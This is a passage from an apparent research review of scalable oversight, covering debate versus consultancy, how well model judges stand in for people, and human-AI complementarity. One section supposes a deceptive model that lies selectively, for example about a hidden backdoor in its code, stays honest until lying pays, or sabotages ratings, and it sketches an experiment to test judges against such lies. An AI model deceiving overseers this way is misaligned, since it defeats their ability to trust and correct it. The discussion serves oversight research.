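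Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval also concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose a body of research contains 90 ordinary errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the ordinary errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Nine ordinary and eight subtle errors remain, so the share of subtle errors rises from 10% to 47% before training has had any effect. Rewarding the agents for research that passes review can then lead them to produce more of the errors that reviewers miss.

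Basing the assessment on a few key papers can reduce the problem, but then people have to trust the agent that selects them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small set of new studies that capture what the larger body of research has found. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could check the smaller set more easily and would have fewer correlations to account for. But if the original papers share a false assumption, the new studies may well repeat it even if they score highly.

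They also propose testing new oversight protocols on questions with complicated correlations that are easy for experts to check but hard for non-experts. Experts would supply the correct answers, and researchers could measure how much each protocol helps the non-experts. Such tests could also provide some of the evidence about human error that Dai found missing, at least for questions that experts can answer.

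## Whether a model judge can stand in for a person

Measuring human error takes many human verdicts, and most debate experiments use a model judge instead. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues used about five million calls to AI models, a scale no experiment with people could match. Their results are useful for designing debates with human judges only if the researchers would have reached the same conclusions using human judges.

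### What a stand-in has to reproduce

Similar accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model judge can stand in for a person, though it is the easiest thing to check. If a person and a model are each right in 70% of debates, they could agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of the verdicts.

A model judge should also make mistakes on the same questions as the person it replaces, because debaters that learn to exploit a judge learn its particular mistakes. It should err in the same direction too, since approving too many wrong answers rewards bad work, while rejecting too many right answers mostly withholds reward from good work.

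A model standing in for a human judge should also respond to better arguments as people do. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, write that a legal judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the more skilful advocate. A protocol could look safe with a model judge but fail with people if better evidence sways the model and better rhetoric sways people.

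### The same score from different verdicts

Rahman and colleagues tested model judges on the same COVID-19 claims as their human judges. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, and people 70.1%. The three seem interchangeable on accuracy alone.

GPT-4o and the human judges gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. If the accuracy figures apply to the same cases, both were wrong in about 14% of them. If their errors were unrelated, that figure would have been 9%. The errors therefore overlap somewhat more than they would by chance, but more than half of GPT-4o's mistakes were on claims that people judged correctly. Two people would also disagree sometimes, so the best comparison would be how often a second person gives the same verdict as the first.

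The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas based on the participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. Rahman and colleagues conclude that such judges have potential for supervising AI systems. But a good imitation of people who are right 70% of the time should also be right about 70% of the time. After debate, GPT-4o's agreement with people's verdicts was 66.1%, no higher than without personas. In consultancy, the personas raised agreement from 52.2%, hardly better than chance, to 64.7%.

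Debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge in this experiment, so researchers would have chosen the same protocol if they had used a model judge instead of people. But they could have misjudged the size of the benefit, which was 19 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B and 10 with people.

### Do models and people find the same arguments convincing?

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each. IBM researchers had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, an automatic debating system. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

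Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. Models with at least 7 billion parameters generally came closer to people's rankings of the speeches than smaller models did, although some advanced models, such as o3, did relatively poorly. The stronger models also gave lower scores than people did, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

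A debate verdict only requires a comparison, so a model that is equally harsh on both sides may still pick the same winner as people would. The harshness matters more if developers use the scores themselves as reward. It could also affect verdicts if one debater's style seems more artificial than the other's. The raters judged the quality of a single speech, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether people and models are equally good at recognising a false argument when an opponent is answering it.

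A model judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's and still be more spread out. If people score three speeches 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and a model scores them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but the gaps between the model's scores are four times as large. *EuroExec* (2026), a comparison of AI models on executive decisions, reports that the scores of a model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, correlated strongly with people's, but that it rated the best models higher than people did and the worst models lower. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which covers 54 model judges, also warns that a high correlation does not guarantee human-like judgement.

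The differences are larger when the question is whether an argument would change somebody's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people explain an opinion and mark replies that changed it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not. Eight models played the author of the original post and decided whether each reply had changed "their" view. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

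κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. Half of the replies had succeeded, so even the best model, GPT-5.5, matched the real author only 58.9% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%.

People were more open to replies that brought in new content, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Confident language helped persuade people but had no clear effect on models. Some models accepted far too many replies and others rejected too many, but the models still agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Testing a debate protocol on several models may therefore give researchers false confidence that the result holds for people.

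A person's reaction to a reply depends on many things that aren't in the post, so another person would also have predicted it imperfectly. A reply can also change somebody's mind without being true. The experiment is a reason to doubt that models respond to arguments as people do, but it does not show whether a model or a person would judge a debate better.

### Debate when the judge lacks the article

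Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as both debaters and four models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. When only the debaters could read the relevant article, debate also beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all four judges did better when they read the article themselves.

The results were less favourable when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics, coding and logic:

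| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Having the debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts did not significantly raise the judges' accuracy, and neither did holding three rounds instead of one. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, mainly when the article was hidden.

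Kenton and colleagues suspect that these results understate what debate can do. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging debates. People have usually heard two sides of an argument before, so they might gain more from debate. But all of these model judges are old and weak by current standards, and newer models may handle debates better.

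### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues used newer models and compared debate with a harder baseline, open consultancy. In their debates, a proposer solved a problem, a critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

Accuracy would have flattered judges who approve everything, so the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

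F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of those verdicts that were right, and R is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

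| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

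The critic classified solutions better than the unaided judge only in the first three pairs. In the other two pairs, the judges also checked less when given a critique, and tended to summarise it instead.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the task was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's code rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and approved the code. When a critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes cannot have a sum of 3, because the minimum is 5, the judge worked through this case and rejected the code.

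In the other example, a critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for this case, though the program contained no such rule, and then confidently dismissed the objection.

In the pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not the debate continued after the critic's first message. One good objection may therefore be enough for a single decision, although later replies could still matter in training.

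Debate reduced the rate at which these three judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, without noticeably increasing how often they rejected correct ones. Before debate, Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions, while the other two models approved too many wrong ones, so the direction of a judge's errors varies even among models.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. Researchers can at least test the two conditions on people, by measuring whether the critic spots wrong answers better than an unaided person does and whether the person checks what the critic says. The second condition may not hold, because human judges in the abandoned pilots on computer code seldom looked anything up.

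### Why did people improve when most models did not?

Carro and colleagues had both people and models judge debates about obscure technologies. In one version the models had no assigned belief, and in another their instructions gave them a true or false general belief about the technology.

| Model judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned belief, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
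| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, but not significantly (p = 0.068). Judging by the percentages, GPT-5.2 gained 11 correct verdicts out of 198 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12 out of 190, so the difference between them depends on few verdicts. People had improved much more than GPT-5.2 did.

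Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts from their training data. A judge who starts at 90% has little room to improve, whereas people knew little about these technologies and could learn from the debate. This would also explain why model judges benefit from debate when they cannot see an article, since they cannot know what it contains. But prior knowledge can only limit a judge's gains, so it does not explain why some judges got worse. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level and moved in opposite directions. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had more room to improve but fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

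A model assigned a belief is a poor substitute for a person who holds it. Claude Sonnet 4's first answers matched its assigned belief about 89% of the time, compared with 67% for people. When the belief was false, debate lowered the model's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, while people with false beliefs became more accurate. The instructions told models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their answers if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its answer may have given more weight to the first instruction.

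The effect of such instructions is also hard to predict. With them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro began to benefit from debate, but GPT-5.2 lost most of its gain. In the COVID-19 experiment, personas with similar instructions made GPT-4o more accurate. Such results are therefore weak evidence about people who hold a belief. However, the instructions cannot explain the declines in models without an assigned belief.

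A third explanation is the gap in skill between judge and debaters. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best with a moderate gap, because a very weak judge cannot follow the arguments and a judge as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them. Carro and colleagues tentatively apply this to their own experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in skill to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate its arguments.

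GPT-5.2 does not fit this account well. It is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and by most measures more capable, so it should have been even closer to the debater, but it was the one that improved. People presumably had the largest gap, and they improved too. The account may be wrong to put all judges on one scale. A person can know far less than Claude Opus 4.5 about supersonic aircraft and still be good at noticing that one side has avoided a question. Elasky and colleagues' measure is more specific because it compares how well the critic and the judge classify the answers at hand.

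*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) systematically varied the capability gap between the judge and the supervised system across several methods of oversight. In Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger, though debate did best for a given gap. All the judges were models, so it is unknown how well people would do at the same gaps.

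### Panels of copies

Carro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from enlarging panels of model judges. With majority voting, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%. This is weak evidence against larger human juries, because the design left little for size to improve. All the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, and half of the panels had a majority with the false belief. If every copy followed its belief, panels of any size would be right half of the time.

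Copies of a model are also likely to make correlated errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated verdicts from one model add little when its errors are correlated. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges based on different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Discussion did not improve the verdicts of people, who differ from one another in other ways.

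### What researchers can conclude about people

If a model judge that cannot see the source becomes more accurate after a debate, the transcript must contain information that helps separate truth from falsehood, though a person might not notice or use it. If the judge becomes less accurate, the debate has misled at least one kind of judge, but people may have resisted the same argument.

Comparisons between protocols seem to carry over from model judges to people better than accuracy figures do. With hidden stories and with COVID-19 claims, both people and models did better with debate than with assigned consultancy. But in Carro and colleagues' experiment, people improved with debate and not with consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy. The size of a benefit, the questions a judge gets wrong and the effect of prior beliefs all differ too much between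 models and people for one to stand in for the other.

A result obtained with one model judge may not hold with another. Yang and colleagues found that changing the model judge can change the scores for the same answers, and that stronger judges still favour certain positions and longer answers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that how well a model can replace human judges varies greatly between datasets.

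Researchers can still use model judges to try out many versions of a protocol cheaply, then test the most promising ones on people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, they would need about 356 independent human verdicts for each of two protocols. At 11 minutes per verdict, as in the COVID-19 experiment, judging both protocols would take about 130 hours. If two people judged some of the same transcripts, researchers could also measure how often people agree, and therefore how much agreement to expect from a good model judge.

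## Debate compared with accepting the AI's answer

Most experiments with human judges compare debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Someone with a question today has a better option than such a consultant. They can ask a capable model and accept its answer. If the model is right 90% of the time and people who judge a debate are right 85% of the time, debate is less accurate than accepting the model's answer, even if it is more accurate than using the consultant.

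### How many right answers can a judge afford to reject?

Suppose a model answers a question with two possible answers and is right with probability m. A judge then reads a debate about the model's answer and accepts or rejects it. Let c be the probability that the judge rejects a wrong answer, and f the probability that the judge rejects a right one.

Someone who accepts every answer is right with probability m. The judge is right after accepting a right answer, which has probability m(1 − f), or after rejecting a wrong one, which has probability (1 − m)c. The gain from judging is therefore

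m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c − m = (1 − m)c − mf.

This is positive only if f is less than c(1 − m)/m. The table applies this condition to a judge who catches half of the model's errors.

| Model's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 questions | Mistaken rejections that cancel the gain | Highest tolerable f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 125 of 250 | 125 of 750 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 5.6% |
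| 99% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 0.5% |

If a model is 99% accurate, even a judge who catches every error will do worse than someone who accepts every answer if the judge rejects more than about 1% of the right ones. In the COVID-19 debates, people abandoned 45% of their own wrong first verdicts and 15% of their right ones. If they treated a model's answers the same way, debate would be no more accurate than accepting the answers when the model was 75% accurate, and nine percentage points less accurate when the model was 90% accurate.

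A critic that attacks every answer equally well raises both c and f. A critic helps only if it objects more convincingly to wrong answers than to right ones, which is why Elasky and colleagues' model judges needed a critic better than themselves at telling right answers from wrong ones. Questions with more than two answers are harder still, because a judge who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

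Hiding the model's answer from the judge does not avoid the problem. If the judge is right with probability a whether or not the model is right, then c = a and f = 1 − a, and the gain is a − m, which is positive only if the judge is more accurate than the model.

A judge's disagreement with the model can be a useful warning even if the judge is less accurate. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree on 260, and the model will be right on 180 of those. Siding with the judge would therefore lower accuracy, but the 260 disagreements include 80 of the model's 100 errors. If an expert checked only those 260 questions and always found the right answer, accuracy would rise to 98%.

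### Did people beat the model by questioning it?

An early experiment suggested that people using a language model could easily do better than the model alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model, and they substantially outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and from QuALITY, with a time limit too short for people to read the whole story.

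In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

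Accepting the AI's answer unless one knows it is wrong can work well without any skill at evaluating arguments. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. The person never rejects a right answer (f = 0) and corrects 30% of the errors (c = 0.3), which raises accuracy by nine points to 79%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. The gain disappears if the model learns everything the person knows.

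The reanalysis does not show that questioning the model made people less accurate, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard and would get more of those wrong anyway. The explanation also doesn't cover QuALITY, where the length of the conversation made no difference and people could hardly have known the answers in advance. Some of the benefit there may have come from reading part of the story and questioning the model about it.

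### A one-turn debate about the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment on topics that few people know well. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants could not look anything up, but they chatted with GPT-3.5 about each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Half also saw arguments the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

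GPT-3.5 answered 75% of the questions correctly on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (p = 0.003). Those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's 75% (p = 0.37). The experiment did not establish that the arguments made people more accurate overall.

The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough estimate of c and f. Each person had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right, so c was 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that people ended up without the right answer on about 18% of the questions the model had answered correctly (f). With a model that is right 75% of the time, f would have had to be below 12.5% for people to be more accurate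 than the model.

People also deserve less credit for the corrections than these figures suggest. In 20 of the 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer itself. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, combined its replies to reach the right answer, or both. In the rest, for example, the answer was recorded incorrectly or the conversation produced no useful information.

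The most encouraging result for debate came from an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance. When the model was wrong, people who had seen arguments for both answers were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). Unlike Kenton and colleagues' model judges, they did not seem to reject more correct answers. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

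### Twenty minutes of research per question

The main study gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions on much the same subjects as before over several weeks. For each question, they first estimated how likely each of the two answers was. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and gave their estimates again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final estimates.

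Half of the participants in this study, which did not include a debate, received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of the word for "cry".

People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the AI gave. Ten people also answered the questions with online research alone. They averaged 73%, but two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and another two scored 50% and 58%.

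Researching a question raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others took a lack of contradictory information as confirmation that the answer was right.

Finding nothing wrong with an answer is some evidence that it is right, so becoming more confident can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose research exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing wrong should then be about 79% sure. But average confidence across all wrong answers, including those the research exposes, should fall to about 63%. If average confidence in wrong answers rises instead, this suggests that people misread what they found or overestimated how thorough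 their search was.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. Automation bias may also have contributed, since people tend to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two biases are hard to separate in this study because everyone in the main groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research.

The list of questions was also not very good. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An opposing debater could present the contradictory evidence directly, so that people wouldn't have to find it themselves. It is unknown whether this would have helped, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as debate over several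 turns.

They also say they know of no published experiment in which any scalable oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. They recommend open consultancy as a baseline for future studies. Accepting every answer would also be a useful baseline, since people who hear the model's case may do worse than if they had simply accepted its answers.

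### When a person and an AI system do better together

The same difficulty appears outside research on scalable oversight. Recchia and colleagues cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI systems did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did worse by this measure on decisions but better when creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better than the people, and usually beat both when the people were better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

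Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. For this to happen, they must make different mistakes, and there must be some way to tell whose answer to use.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind in which combining AI and human verdicts was more accurate than using either alone. An AI system with access to a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using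 people's verdicts on these sentences and the system's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Selecting the 280 uncertain sentences helped because the gain condition was easier to meet on them. To improve on the AI's answers over all the sentences, people could reject right answers at no more than 14% of the rate at which they caught errors. On the uncertain sentences, the limit was 65%.

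Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy. It showed people the system's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the system was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing people the system's reasoning and verdict helped more when the system was right, but misled them when it was wrong.

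One of the nine kinds of help was a single-turn debate, which gave people one written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate did not mislead people when the system's own verdict was wrong, but it didn't help them when that verdict was right, and they were no more accurate than without help. This was a weak version of debate, because the model had not learned to argue both sides and people had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help. They may have ignored the arguments.

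With the evidence and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with more experienced people, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it might work less well on new ones.

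### Fewer corrections behind a better average

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for complementarity on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included detecting deception and recognising unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and combined them by vote, usually with three people per question.

They define the opportunity as the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong, and the risk as the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. In the gain condition, the opportunity is (1 − m)c and the risk is mf. For Claude Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so replacing its answers with people's would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Choosing the correct answer whenever either people or the model had it would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.

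Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help other than debate. Sonnet offered people three possible answers with short reasons, while Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table compares people's answers with those of the model that helped them. The error rates in the third column are calculated from the published figures.

| People's answers | Right when the model was wrong (c) | Wrong when the model was right (f) | Gain over accepting the model's answer |
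|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 24% | −2.8 points |
| With Sonnet's three answers | 20.6% | 16% | −3.6 points |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22% | −0.9 points |
| With Gemini's division of the task | 21.8% | 11% | +1.1 points |

In the last row, people did slightly better than the model, although they corrected far fewer of its errors than they had without help. They more than made up for this by agreeing with the model more often when it was right. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the help had improved oversight. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's work on assisting people who rate AI outputs, Bridgers (2024) had pointed out that help can raise average accuracy and still make people less accurate when the model is wrong.

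The comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups other than the help could have affected the results. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 combinations of ways to choose between the person's answer and the model's. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. People and models made different mistakes, but their confidence poorly predicted which was right.

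### What if the model might be lying?

Average accuracy counts every error equally, which makes sense if a model's errors are accidental and similarly important. But a deceptive model could choose which questions to get wrong. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and lies in response to the other ten, all about whether code it has written contains a hidden way for an attacker to get in. Accepting its answers would be dangerous even though 99% of them are correct.

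Suppose a judge catches half of the lies and mistakenly rejects 2% of the honest answers. The judge corrects five answers and spoils about 20, so average accuracy falls by 1.5 points. If a missed lie costs L times as much as a mistaken rejection, judging is worthwhile when

(1 − m)cL > mf.

Here that means L must exceed about four. If a mistaken rejection leads to an hour of extra checking and a missed lie lets an attacker into a company's systems, the judge is well worth having.

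High past accuracy also doesn't guarantee an honest answer to the next question, because a model could answer honestly until it had something to gain by lying. One reason Jain and colleagues give for keeping people involved is that AI systems might sabotage the rating of other systems.

This is a good argument for judging debates by the errors they catch, but it doesn't show that debates catch lies. Most of the errors in these experiments were honest mistakes, which can be easier to expose than lies. Many people who corrected GPT-3.5 did so by getting it to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues expect this to fail against a competent deceiver that keeps its story consistent. Sending only low-confidence answers to people would also fail if the model gave the same false answer every time.

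Experiments that assign consultants and debaters an answer to defend do include deliberate falsehoods. But judges in those experiments had reason to expect a falsehood half the time, and some of the models argued unconvincingly for false answers. People may be much less careful with a model that has been right on the last 99 questions.

### A test of protection against deception

A suitable experiment would measure c on deliberate lies and f on honest answers, with judges who expect the model to be right. It could work as follows:

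1. Researchers train a model to answer most questions honestly and to lie on a few, choosing lies that it expects judges to believe.
2. They tell judges that the model is usually right, without saying which answers might be lies.
3. They randomly assign judges to see only the answer, hear the model's case for it, or read a debate in which another AI system argues against it. All judges have the same amount of time.
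4. They report separately how often judges reject lies and honest answers.

In some debates, the opposing debater should be a copy of the same model, since developers may have no other system capable enough to challenge it. A copy might not expose the model's lie even if it could, and an experiment that always used an honest opponent would not detect this.

Researchers should also check why judges reject an answer. A judge who rejects a lie because of a spurious objection reaches the right verdict, but the same objection might succeed against an honest answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) could help with this check. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and contain long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Researchers could ask judges to name the flaw and compare their answers with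 the experts' notes. They could also test whether debaters rely more on spurious objections as the questions become harder.

A realistic test would need many verdicts. If the model lies on 1% of questions, 10,000 verdicts would include only about 100 on lies, enough to estimate c to within about ten percentage points. Collecting them at the pace of the COVID-19 experiment would take more than 1,800 hours for each protocol. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.5%, researchers would need about 600 verdicts on honest answers with no mistaken rejections. They could reduce the total by including more lies, but judges who often see lies are likely to be more suspicious than in real use.

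## Two-sided AI help for people making decisions

Few people will want to read a debate about every question they ask, even if debate protects them from a deceptive model. A tool could show the case for and against each answer, or offer a critic only to users who ask for one. It could also hold a debate only when two AI systems disagree. Or users could read every debate but act only on the verdicts they feel sure about.

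| Form of help | What the person reads | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases every time | Two opposing arguments | Reading time on every question | A good case for a wrong answer talks people out of a right one |
| Critic on request | One answer, plus objections if they ask | Little, unless they ask | People who are confidently wrong don't ask |
| Debate on disagreement | One answer, or a debate if two systems differ | A second system has to answer every question | Both systems make the same mistake |
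| Confidence threshold | A debate on every question | Reading time, plus another way to decide the unsettled cases | People are sometimes sure of a wrong verdict |

### Both sides of every claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested the first form on 80 people recruited online. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 read passages from Wikipedia and judged 78% of the claims correctly. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and the other four groups each received a different kind of help. The table gives separate results for the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and those it got wrong. The overall figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

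| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

Seeing both arguments instead of one explanation made people much less likely to accept GPT-3.5's mistakes, but it also lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points on the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, showing both arguments would prevent 21 mistakes and cause 126 in every 1,000 claims. Showing both would improve average accuracy only if the model was right less than 60% of the time. With the model that was right 90% of the time, a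 user might still want both arguments if accepting a wrong answer was more than six times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

Some of the arguments for the wrong verdict were very convincing. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. GPT-3.5's argument for the claim cited Wikipedia as ranking him third, and its argument against cited Wikipedia as ranking him fifth, which was correct. Readers could not tell which citation was genuine. A verified quotation, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, could have shown which ranking was correct.

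Other arguments for the wrong answer ended up supporting the right one. When GPT-3.5 had to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it objected that Neptune has 14. In about 27% of the explanations for their verdicts, people mentioned that both sides had ended up supporting the same answer. They would not have had this help from a model that was better at defending falsehoods.

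The Wikipedia passages worked about as well as the two arguments when GPT-3.5 was wrong, and somewhat better when it was right. People took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a single explanation. Neither argument replied to the other, so the experiment doesn't show what a rebuttal would have added.

A session of 20 claims is also too short to reveal how habits change. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that people in his research relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When the systems later made mistakes, people missed even obvious ones. Regularly reading both sides might keep users more alert, although under time pressure they may start to skip the second argument.

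### People seldom ask for a critic when they feel sure

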